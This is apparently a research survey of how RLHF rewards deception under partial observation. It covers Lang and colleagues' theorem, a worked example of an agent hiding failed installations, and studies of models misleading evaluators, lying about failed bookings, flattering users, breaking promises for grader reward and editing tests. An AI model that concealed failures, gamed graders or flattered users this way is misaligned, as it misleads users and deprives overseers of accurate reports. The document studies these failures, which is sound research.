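| What the human sees | Whatever the game specifies, and the AI's actions can affect it | Pairs of outputs, which the comparison formula treats as fully visible |
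| Whether the AI stays uncertain while acting | It can update its belief about θ after every human action | The policy maximises one fixed estimate |

The timing affects whose wishes the AI learns. In a forum comment on ChatGPT, the researcher Rachel Freedman asked whether RLHF aligns the model with the contractors who rank its outputs and then carries their values over to its users. An assistance game would let the AI keep updating towards the person it is helping. ChatGPT users can now rate replies, and Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to train on those ratings, but such training can only affect later versions of the model. A chatbot can adapt to what a user writes, because the conversation is part of its input, but under RLHF it learns to do this only as far as raters reward it.

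The narrow choice of actions also limits what raters can teach. *AssistanceZero* points out that the two conversations in a comparison normally differ only in the assistant's last message. A clarifying question may save the user an hour, but the rater has to judge it before seeing the benefit. The problem was worse in the paper's own test, a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps someone build a house. More than half of the assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The researchers left full RLHF out of their comparison partly for this reason.

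Emmons and colleagues also say that RLHF "can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games". This is a different claim from saying that RLHF is a small game inside a larger one, and it raises the question of how well the algorithm works. It can work extremely well in the restricted game. If raters see everything relevant and follow the comparison formula, then after unlimited comparisons the AI has no need to ask more questions and can rely on a single estimate.

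The same algorithm is crude when evidence is limited or when a new user's wishes differ from the raters'. The assistant that is 80% sure its user wants tea should ask whenever the penalty for asking, c, is below 0.4. An algorithm that has fixed its estimate at "tea" expects the full reward of 1 from serving tea and 1 − c from asking, so it never asks, however small c is. Raters could correct this particular habit by preferring replies that ask, but the designers would then rely on the raters to notice when a question is worthwhile. In the general game, the assistant works that out from its own uncertainty.

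### What generality costs

RLHF is easier to solve than the general assistance game that contains it. It reduces to fitting a network and running single-agent reinforcement learning, both of which laboratories do at enormous scale. The general game has no such reduction. Once both players have private observations, the coordinator shortcut no longer works, and finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard again. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game, but even these have a guarantee weaker than optimality, which compares the players' total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best policy pair would have earned.

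Reward-rational choice has a similar gap between definition and method. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the framework's treatment of demonstrations can't generally be applied directly, because the option set may be infinite. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) agree that the framework doesn't by itself provide a scalable way to learn from several kinds of feedback. They instead train one network on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together to output a mean and a variance for each action's reward. On simulated benchmarks, this combination beat learning from any one type. But they don't model every type as a Boltzmann choice. For instance, they treat a stop as an event that becomes more likely as the robot's mistakes accumulate. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026)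 still applies the original formulas to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and off switches.

The extra generality also creates new sources of error. An RLHF rater's options are on the screen, but for most other behaviour the designer has to guess what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes they saw both will treat the purchase as evidence that they like flashy packaging. With the numbers from the thermostat example, its belief that they do would rise from 0.50 to 0.77. It should stay at 0.50, because a shopper who sees only one option will pick it whatever their preferences.

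Their simulations on small grid maps suggest that many such errors are harmless, since the median loss was zero in every category they tested. The worst losses came when the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and only the robot considered the best one. In one realistic case, the simulated person assumed that a demonstration had to end at the square marked "goal", so they gave a long one that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava, and it learned a badly wrong reward. In extreme cases, a robot can come to believe the opposite of the truth.

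The assumption about how people choose carries a similar risk. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew which bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes they saw both will underestimate the larger reward. RLHF relies on the same assumption about its raters and shares this weakness, but the mistake has more chances to occur in a framework that draws conclusions from everything people do. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

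## Why does training on human judgements reward deception?

RLHF relies on the assumption that its evaluators saw everything relevant, just as the robot assumes that a shopper saw both packs of peanuts. Lang and colleagues dropped the assumption about evaluators, kept the rest of the standard theory, and worked out what training then rewards.

### What an evaluator's choices measure

When the evaluator observes everything, unlimited comparisons recover the true return G up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. When the evaluator sees only the observations O(s) from a course of events s, they have to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues represent this guess as a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that the evaluator gives to s′ after observing o. The belief can be any probability distribution, even an unreasonable one. The evaluator then compares observations by their expected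 return under B, following the usual Boltzmann rule. In the terms of reward-rational choice, the belief is the grounding function.

The training algorithm takes no account of this. It treats each choice as a verdict on the actual events, inverts σ as usual, and arrives at

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every s′,

again up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the events that policy π produces, when it should maximise J(π), the average of G. J measures how good events are, and J_obs measures how good they look.

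For example, the resident who can read only the hallway display values an evening with a warm bedroom at 7 and one with a cold bedroom at 2. When the display shows 70°F, they think there is an 80% chance that the bedroom is warm too, so they rate the evening at 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6. The reward model learns to score every such evening at 6, even when the bedroom is cold.

More data would not help, because the reward model already predicts the resident's choices perfectly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and traces the problem to the preferences themselves rather than to a failure in modelling them.

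### Two ways to look better

An evaluator can err in either direction:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The resident overestimates a cold evening by 4 and underestimates a warm one by 1. Averaging these errors over the events that a policy π produces gives the policy's average overestimation error, Ē⁺(π), and average underestimation error, Ē⁻(π).

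Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy, which in their theorem is the policy with the highest true return J. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its Ē⁻ and J are both lower.

Deceptive inflation formalizes an existing description of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. Overjustification describes an AI that gives up real value to correct an unfairly low opinion of its work. In an interview with Filan for the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons illustrated both with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. In deceptive inflation, the child sweeps the dirt under the couch. In overjustification, the child carries the broom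 through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, can see the cleaning happening.

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given state always looks the same to the evaluator, though different states may look alike. Suppose π* is a truly best policy that does not maximise J_obs, and π_obs maximises J_obs but is not truly best. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

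The proof is short. At most one of the two errors can be above zero for any course of events, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so Ē⁺ must rise, Ē⁻ must fall, or both. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is called overjustification.

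In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality. If a policy's true return is 3 below the best policy's, it can score highest under J_obs only if the evaluator's error favours it over the best policy by at least 3.

An evaluator's errors make training go wrong only when they favour one policy over another. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF selects the best policy even though the evaluator overestimates it, and others in which it selects an inferior policy that the evaluator underestimates.

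### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent first installs Nvidia's graphics drivers, which always works and is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. This succeeds with probability p and is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent has three options after the drivers:

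- stop
- install CUDA with normal logging, which records success or failure
- install CUDA with "2> /dev/null" added to the command, which discards any error messages

The evaluator dislikes a hidden failure more than an open one, by an extra penalty r. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping: the drivers went in, and nothing follows. Let p_H be the probability that the evaluator, on seeing this quiet log, gives to a hidden failure. The total return is then −4 − r if they are right to be suspicious and 1 if the agent simply stopped, so they rate the quiet log at

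p_H(−4 − r) + (1 − p_H) · 1 = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

This gives the true and apparent returns of each option:

| After the drivers | True return J | Apparent return J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| Install, errors shown | 11p − 4(1 − p) | The same |
| Install, errors hidden | 11p − (4 + r)(1 − p) | 11p + (1 − p)(1 − p_H(5 + r)) |

With r = 1, the numbers for a likely and an unlikely installation are:

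| Chance of success | Option | True return | Apparent, p_H = 0.5 | Apparent, p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| p = 0.5 | Errors shown | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| p = 0.5 | Errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| p = 0.1 | Stop | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| p = 0.1 | Errors shown | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| p = 0.1 | Errors hidden | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

Bold marks the best option in each column for each value of p. When p = 0.5, the agent should install CUDA and show any errors. An evaluator with p_H = 0.5 instead trains it to hide errors, and overestimates the result by 1.5 on average.

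Hiding errors makes a difference only when the installation fails. The evaluator rates a visible failure at −4 and a quiet log at 1 − p_H(5 + r), so hiding pays as long as

p_H < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. An evaluator who thinks a failure is hidden in four in five quiet logs therefore still rewards concealment, because an open failure looks even worse to them. If they mind hidden failures much more, with r = 5, the threshold drops to one half. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success.

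Lang and colleagues tested this in a small simulation. They trained a reward model on a simulated evaluator's choices within all 28 pairs of possible event sequences, then computed the best policy under that model. As they varied r and p_H with p fixed at 0.5, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts.

Greater scepticism therefore works when p = 0.5, but not when p = 0.1. At p = 0.1, CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a sceptical evaluator takes the resulting quiet log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training selects an attempt to install CUDA with errors shown, and the true return falls from 1 to −2.5. This is overjustification, because the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding one. With a more trusting evaluator, training selects the same attempt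 with errors hidden, and the true return is −3.4.

When p is above zero but below 1/3, stopping is the best option, but RLHF never produces an agent that stops, whatever the value of p_H. An attempt with hidden errors leaves either the same log as stopping or a log that shows a success, so on average it always looks better than stopping.

Evaluators also can't always fix the problem by choosing between observations differently. In another of the paper's examples, one action always gives a mediocre result and another always gives a poor one. A third usually gives an excellent result that looks identical to the mediocre one, but occasionally gives the poor one. If the evaluator prefers the appearance shared by the excellent and mediocre results, the mediocre action scores highest because it produces that appearance every time. If they prefer the appearance of the poor result, the poor action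 scores highest. Either way, the third action scores lower than one of the others.

### Paying to prove success

In the second software example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal NumPy command records only errors, so the log looks the same whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or stops after Python. A verbose option also records successes, but it produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, which carries a penalty of r.

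With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the true returns are 1 for stopping, 3 for the normal installation and 2.5 for the verbose one. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that a quiet log means NumPy is installed. The evaluator then estimates a return of 5.5 for stopping, compared with 2.75 for the normal installation and 2.5 for the verbose one. RLHF therefore selects a policy that skips the job and lets the evaluator assume it was done. This policy meets both definitions because the evaluator overestimates the agent's work and no longer underestimates quiet successes.

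If the evaluator is only 10% confident, stopping appears to be worth 1.5 and the normal installation 0.75, so the verbose installation appears best at 2.5. The option that appears best changes at a confidence of 30%, and the simulation matched this prediction in all but four of the settings tested. The normal installation is actually the best choice, but it never appears best at any confidence level, because it leaves either the same quiet log as stopping or an error message.

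Verbose logging loses only 0.5 here, while skipping the installation loses 2. Filan suggested that overjustification is a kind of tax for guarding against deception. Emmons agreed, but added more hopefully that an AI that benefits from inflating its evaluator's opinion also benefits from informing them about what it has done well. The tax can still be large, as in the CUDA example with p = 0.1, where it was 3.5.

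### Deception without intent

The agent can learn to deceive in this way without knowing that an evaluator exists. During training, it might happen to add the command that discards errors. The log then looks cleaner, the ratings improve, and reinforcement learning makes the command more likely. Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately covers deception learned by trial and error, without implying anything about the agent's mental processes. Other researchers include intention in their definitions of deception.

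Defining deception without reference to intention has some odd consequences. If a robot opens the fridge and its owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house, it is hard to blame the robot for the owner's false belief. Emmons replied that the definition fits best when the policy is the product of optimisation, because training would then favour opening the fridge only if doing so earned better ratings.

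The choice of reference policy causes a similar difficulty. If the reference is the truly best policy, and that policy teaches the evaluator a great deal, a policy that teaches them less can count as deceptive. Lang and colleagues considered letting readers plug in any reference policy, but Emmons said that this made the definition's meaning too easy to change. These objections affect which policies should be called deceptive, but not the calculation of which policy training favours.

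The selected policy may even hide things it did not cause. In one of the paper's examples, an episode sometimes begins in a very bad state by chance. RLHF then favours passing up a later reward, because collecting it would reveal how the episode began.

### Beyond reward models

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. Lang and colleagues rely on a 2023 result by Hejna and Sadigh about inverse preference learning, a family of methods that includes direct preference optimisation. These methods converge on a policy that maximises the implicit reward that best matches the evaluator's choices. If those choices rest on partial observations, the implicit return is again G_obs.

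The equation at the centre of the proof compares how good events are with how good they look, and nothing in it is specific to RLHF. Emmons expects the same trade-off wherever an AI maximises a person's belief about its results. Filan pointed out that people create the same selection pressure when they pick whichever system looks best, even if the AI isn't maximising anything. An AI judge that reads only the log faces the same ambiguity as a human would.

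### Evaluators who know what to expect

In all these examples, the evaluator's belief depends on what they see but not on the policy that produced it. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs = J if the evaluator knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

The CUDA example with p = 0.5 and r = 1 shows why. Someone who knows that the agent always attempts the installation and hides errors will infer from a quiet log that the installation failed, and rate it at −5. They rate a visible success at 11, so their average rating is 3, the true expected return. If they know that the agent always stops, they rate the same quiet log at 1, which is also correct. More generally, a perfect reasoner may overestimate the return in some cases and underestimate it in others, but their estimates average out to the true expected return. Such an evaluator could give correct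 feedback without any observations, by calculating how well the policy does.

Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. They also require more than good calibration, which is being right on average about what happened when a log is quiet. A well-calibrated evaluator who doesn't know which policy is running must give every quiet log the same score. Emmons gives the example of a robot working in a room without a camera, where even a perfect reasoner lacks the evidence to tell good work from bad.

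Real evaluators fall in between, because they can learn from experience. If they found out that the agent always hid its errors, they would raise p_H to 1, and hiding them would no longer benefit the agent in the CUDA example with p = 0.5. But their suspicion would then shape the next policy, and they might need different beliefs to evaluate it. Filan described this as an equilibrium problem in which the AI overjustifies if the evaluator strongly suspects deception and deceives if they barely suspect it. The evaluator also has to give ratings before training has settled on a final policy. Emmons said that he and his colleagues had considered having evaluators choose their beliefs strategically to get better behaviour, but had not analysed how training would reach a good equilibrium.

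*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a case in which the judge's beliefs do match the strategies in use. Two chatbots answer the same question. One has the answer, the other has to invent one, and each is rewarded only for being chosen. The judge has a rough idea of the truth and tries to pick the informed chatbot. In the judge's best equilibrium, the informed chatbot gives the true answer. When both answers fit what the judge knows, the judge leans towards the more extreme one, which offsets the advantage of safe, plausible answers. If the judge broke these ties at random, the incentive to say what sounds likely would return.

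This is a counterexample to the idea that rewarding approval always makes an informed AI lie, but honesty is easier to encourage here than in the software examples. The informed chatbot loses nothing by being truthful, and the judge can expose its rival by comparing the informed chatbot's answer with the judge's own information. In the software examples, an agent whose installation failed has a reason to hide the failure, and the evaluator can't check for it because the log doesn't show it.

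### Other limits of the theory

The step that inverts σ requires deterministic observations. If the same state can look different on different occasions, that step no longer produces G_obs, and the theorem doesn't establish what RLHF would maximise. The theory also lets the reward model give each whole sequence of events its own score. Emmons suggested that a system that instead inferred a reward for each state might learn that evaluators valued the successful installation, not the long log that proved it.

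The model assumes a single evaluator with fixed preferences, which Lang and colleagues justify by citing raters who all follow the same written guidelines. It also describes only the policies that training would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Real training stops short of that, so the theorem identifies an incentive but doesn't show how often a given AI system will act on it. Measuring that takes experiments on trained language models.

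Some of the model's simplifications probably make the problem look milder than it is. In the model, observations depend only on the state of the world, which leaves out an AI that reports its own results, such as an asset manager that tells clients their money is growing when it isn't. *RLHS* (2025) adds that the model covers only what matters during the interaction and ignores the harm done when people later act on what the AI led them to believe.

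The belief B is the hardest part to carry over to real tasks. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to entire sequences of states, and propose that people think in terms of broader features of what happened. This version also covers an evaluator who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a proof beyond their competence. Li and colleagues argue that beliefs written out by hand don't transfer to the open-ended tasks of AI agents, which is an obstacle to fixes that rely on modelling the evaluator's beliefs.

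Letting evaluators see everything during training would remove the incentive that Lang and colleagues describe, but it would not guarantee honesty afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. An agent that reports what it believes and an agent that predicts what its evaluators will accept give the same answers whenever the evaluators are right, so training cannot distinguish between them. Their answers differ only once the evaluators start to make mistakes.

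## Have models trained on human feedback been found to mislead people?

An early case came from the experiments by Christiano and colleagues that introduced RLHF. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Evaluators watching the video had trouble judging depth, so the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

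The hand example fits the formal account well, because evaluators couldn't tell a real grasp from a fake one. But training can also produce a misleading model in other ways. Evaluators may prefer flattery even when they can see everything, or the model may have learned to pursue the grade itself, using its predictions of what the grader wants. Showing evaluators more helps when a fault is hidden, but it doesn't stop them from preferring flattery.

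### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for hidden faults using language models and human evaluators. In a reading task, each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

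The researchers compared the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without telling evaluators which version they were judging. They trained the reading model with two rewards, one from a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from one fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

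RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their work more often and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, fitted to similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, fitted to Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
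| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On these questions, the reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow after training. In one example, the earlier version's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, and the evaluator easily found its mistake. The later version's program passed only 27%, but its nested loops were hard to follow and it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

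The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being lazy. Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train models with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

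Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious flaws in the reading experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). During training, the model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases were not enough to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward arguments for being convincing but couldn't check whether they were correct. When they reran the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

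They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage available to both models. This required a newer language model that could handle longer texts, which they also asked to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that people with little time can't check long articles either, so a reward model without the passage imitates a realistic evaluator. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. Chandna and colleagues, however, go too far in attributing the effect entirely to the missing text. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the new prompts,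 accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on either the older model or its prompts.

Their case against the programming result is weaker. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if these issues explained most of the effect. The programming experiment is therefore the better evidence that models learn to exploit what evaluators fail to check. Its main weakness is that the reward came from two simple tests and not from people, but the test results correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

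### Training on users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had already co-led a study of it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The chatbot started out with safety training and behaved well in nearly all the situations they set up.

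In one of these, a user asks the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to act as if it hadn't tried yet. This is nearly the same problem as the failed CUDA installation, with the user as the evaluator who reads only the log.

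The researchers tried to fix this by having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter that catches false statements doesn't remove the incentive to avoid bad ratings, which the chatbot now did more subtly.

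In two other situations, the chatbot's replies had no hidden fault. Some users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and others asked political questions that revealed their own views. Both groups read the whole reply and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them, so it learned to encourage the harmful plans and to agree with even the most extreme opinions.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who did. They gave these susceptible users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied independence. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so the chatbot scored highest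 by telling the two groups apart. The effect persisted when the backgrounds did not directly describe anyone as gullible.

Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the study shows how training on such ratings affects a chatbot, but not how many real people give them.

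### The GPT-4o update

A related problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

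The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is evidence that people reward flattery they can see. It is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

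OpenAI also relied on users' approval when deciding whether to release the model. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Because the company had also used users' approval to train the model, the trial was unlikely to expose a problem with that training.

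### Do people prefer flattery?

If people generally prefer flattery, the preference should be visible in the data that developers train on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three public collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains crowd workers' choices, Chatbot Arena contains users' votes, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. An AI grader, which had matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items, rated how far each reply agreed with the user:

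| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement is small, and some of it is legitimate, since a reply should agree with a user who is right. When the user made a false claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that annotators generally prefer agreement. The result seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

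But a small preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the conditions for this. Suppose raters choose the reply that agrees with a false claim 55% of the time. Since σ(0.2) is about 0.55, where σ is the logistic function, the reward model scores agreement 0.2 higher than correction. The best policy under the usual KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. A model that agreed with the claim 50% of the time before training would then agree 88% of the time, but one that started at 1% would reach only about 7%, so training has less effect on a model that already rarely agrees with the claim. In the paper's experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

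Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. They also trained a small model using an AI judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with rubrics that played down those values. A sycophantic reply from a current chatbot is therefore not, by itself, evidence that human raters rewarded flattery.

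### Pursuing the grade itself

A chatbot that lies about bookings may be repeating behaviour that earned good ratings, without representing the rating process. When Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. That reasoning gives little sign that the chatbot was deliberately pursuing ratings, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

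Behaviour alone usually can't show whether a model is pursuing the grade or doing what developers intend, since the two look the same while the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader liked double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership liked single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the snapshot was following the grader.

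Two features of the design rule out simpler explanations. A model that learned only about the grader's taste might act as if users shared it, so the documents always describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. The researchers also left the preferences out of the prompt, because models often recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they predict the testers want.

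Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the growing effect was specific to the grader rather than a general increase in obedience to authority.

A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

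| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though the copy that learned this also believed that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports for regulators.

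Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned the model's particular ways of cheating, so training that rewarded cheating had apparently made it more sensitive to the grader in general.

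This is the most direct evidence that training can teach a model to pursue the grade, but it comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The grader in the documents is an automatic one that scores code, so the study does not show that ratings from people have the same effect. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the documents sometimes don't change a model's behavior even when it can recall their content.

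Højmark and colleagues list signs of the same tendency in newer models. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training, and when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

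### What would count against the theory

The theorem by Lang and colleagues follows from its assumptions, so no experiment can refute it, but one could show that it explains little about real language models. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice on the same task and change only what the evaluators see. If the model concealed its failures just as often when evaluators could see everything, hidden information would not be the cause. If it kept reporting failures after long training under evaluators who couldn't detect them and who marked down honest reports, the incentive to conceal them would matter little in practice.

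None of the language-model experiments makes exactly this comparison. Wen and colleagues' control replaced the whole reward with correctness. Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to the model as well as to its evaluator, so accuracy may have risen because the model could now find the answer. Williams and colleagues never let their users see the booking error. The robot hand example comes closest, because the white lines changed what the evaluators could see and apparently little else, but OpenAI published no measurements of it.

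The theorem concerns evaluators who misjudge what happened, so it isn't tested by the evidence on flattery, where evaluators understand a reply but like it for the wrong reasons. None of these studies measured overjustification, the other kind of failure the theorem predicts.

Better accuracy would not be enough to show that a model doesn't mislead people. The theorem compares the trained model with the best possible one, whereas these experiments mostly compare it with an earlier version. A model whose accuracy rises from 49% to 72% could still have become better at making its wrong answers convincing. Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge those answers, so their corrected experiment does not rule this out.

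## Can a learner correct for what the evaluator missed or misjudged?

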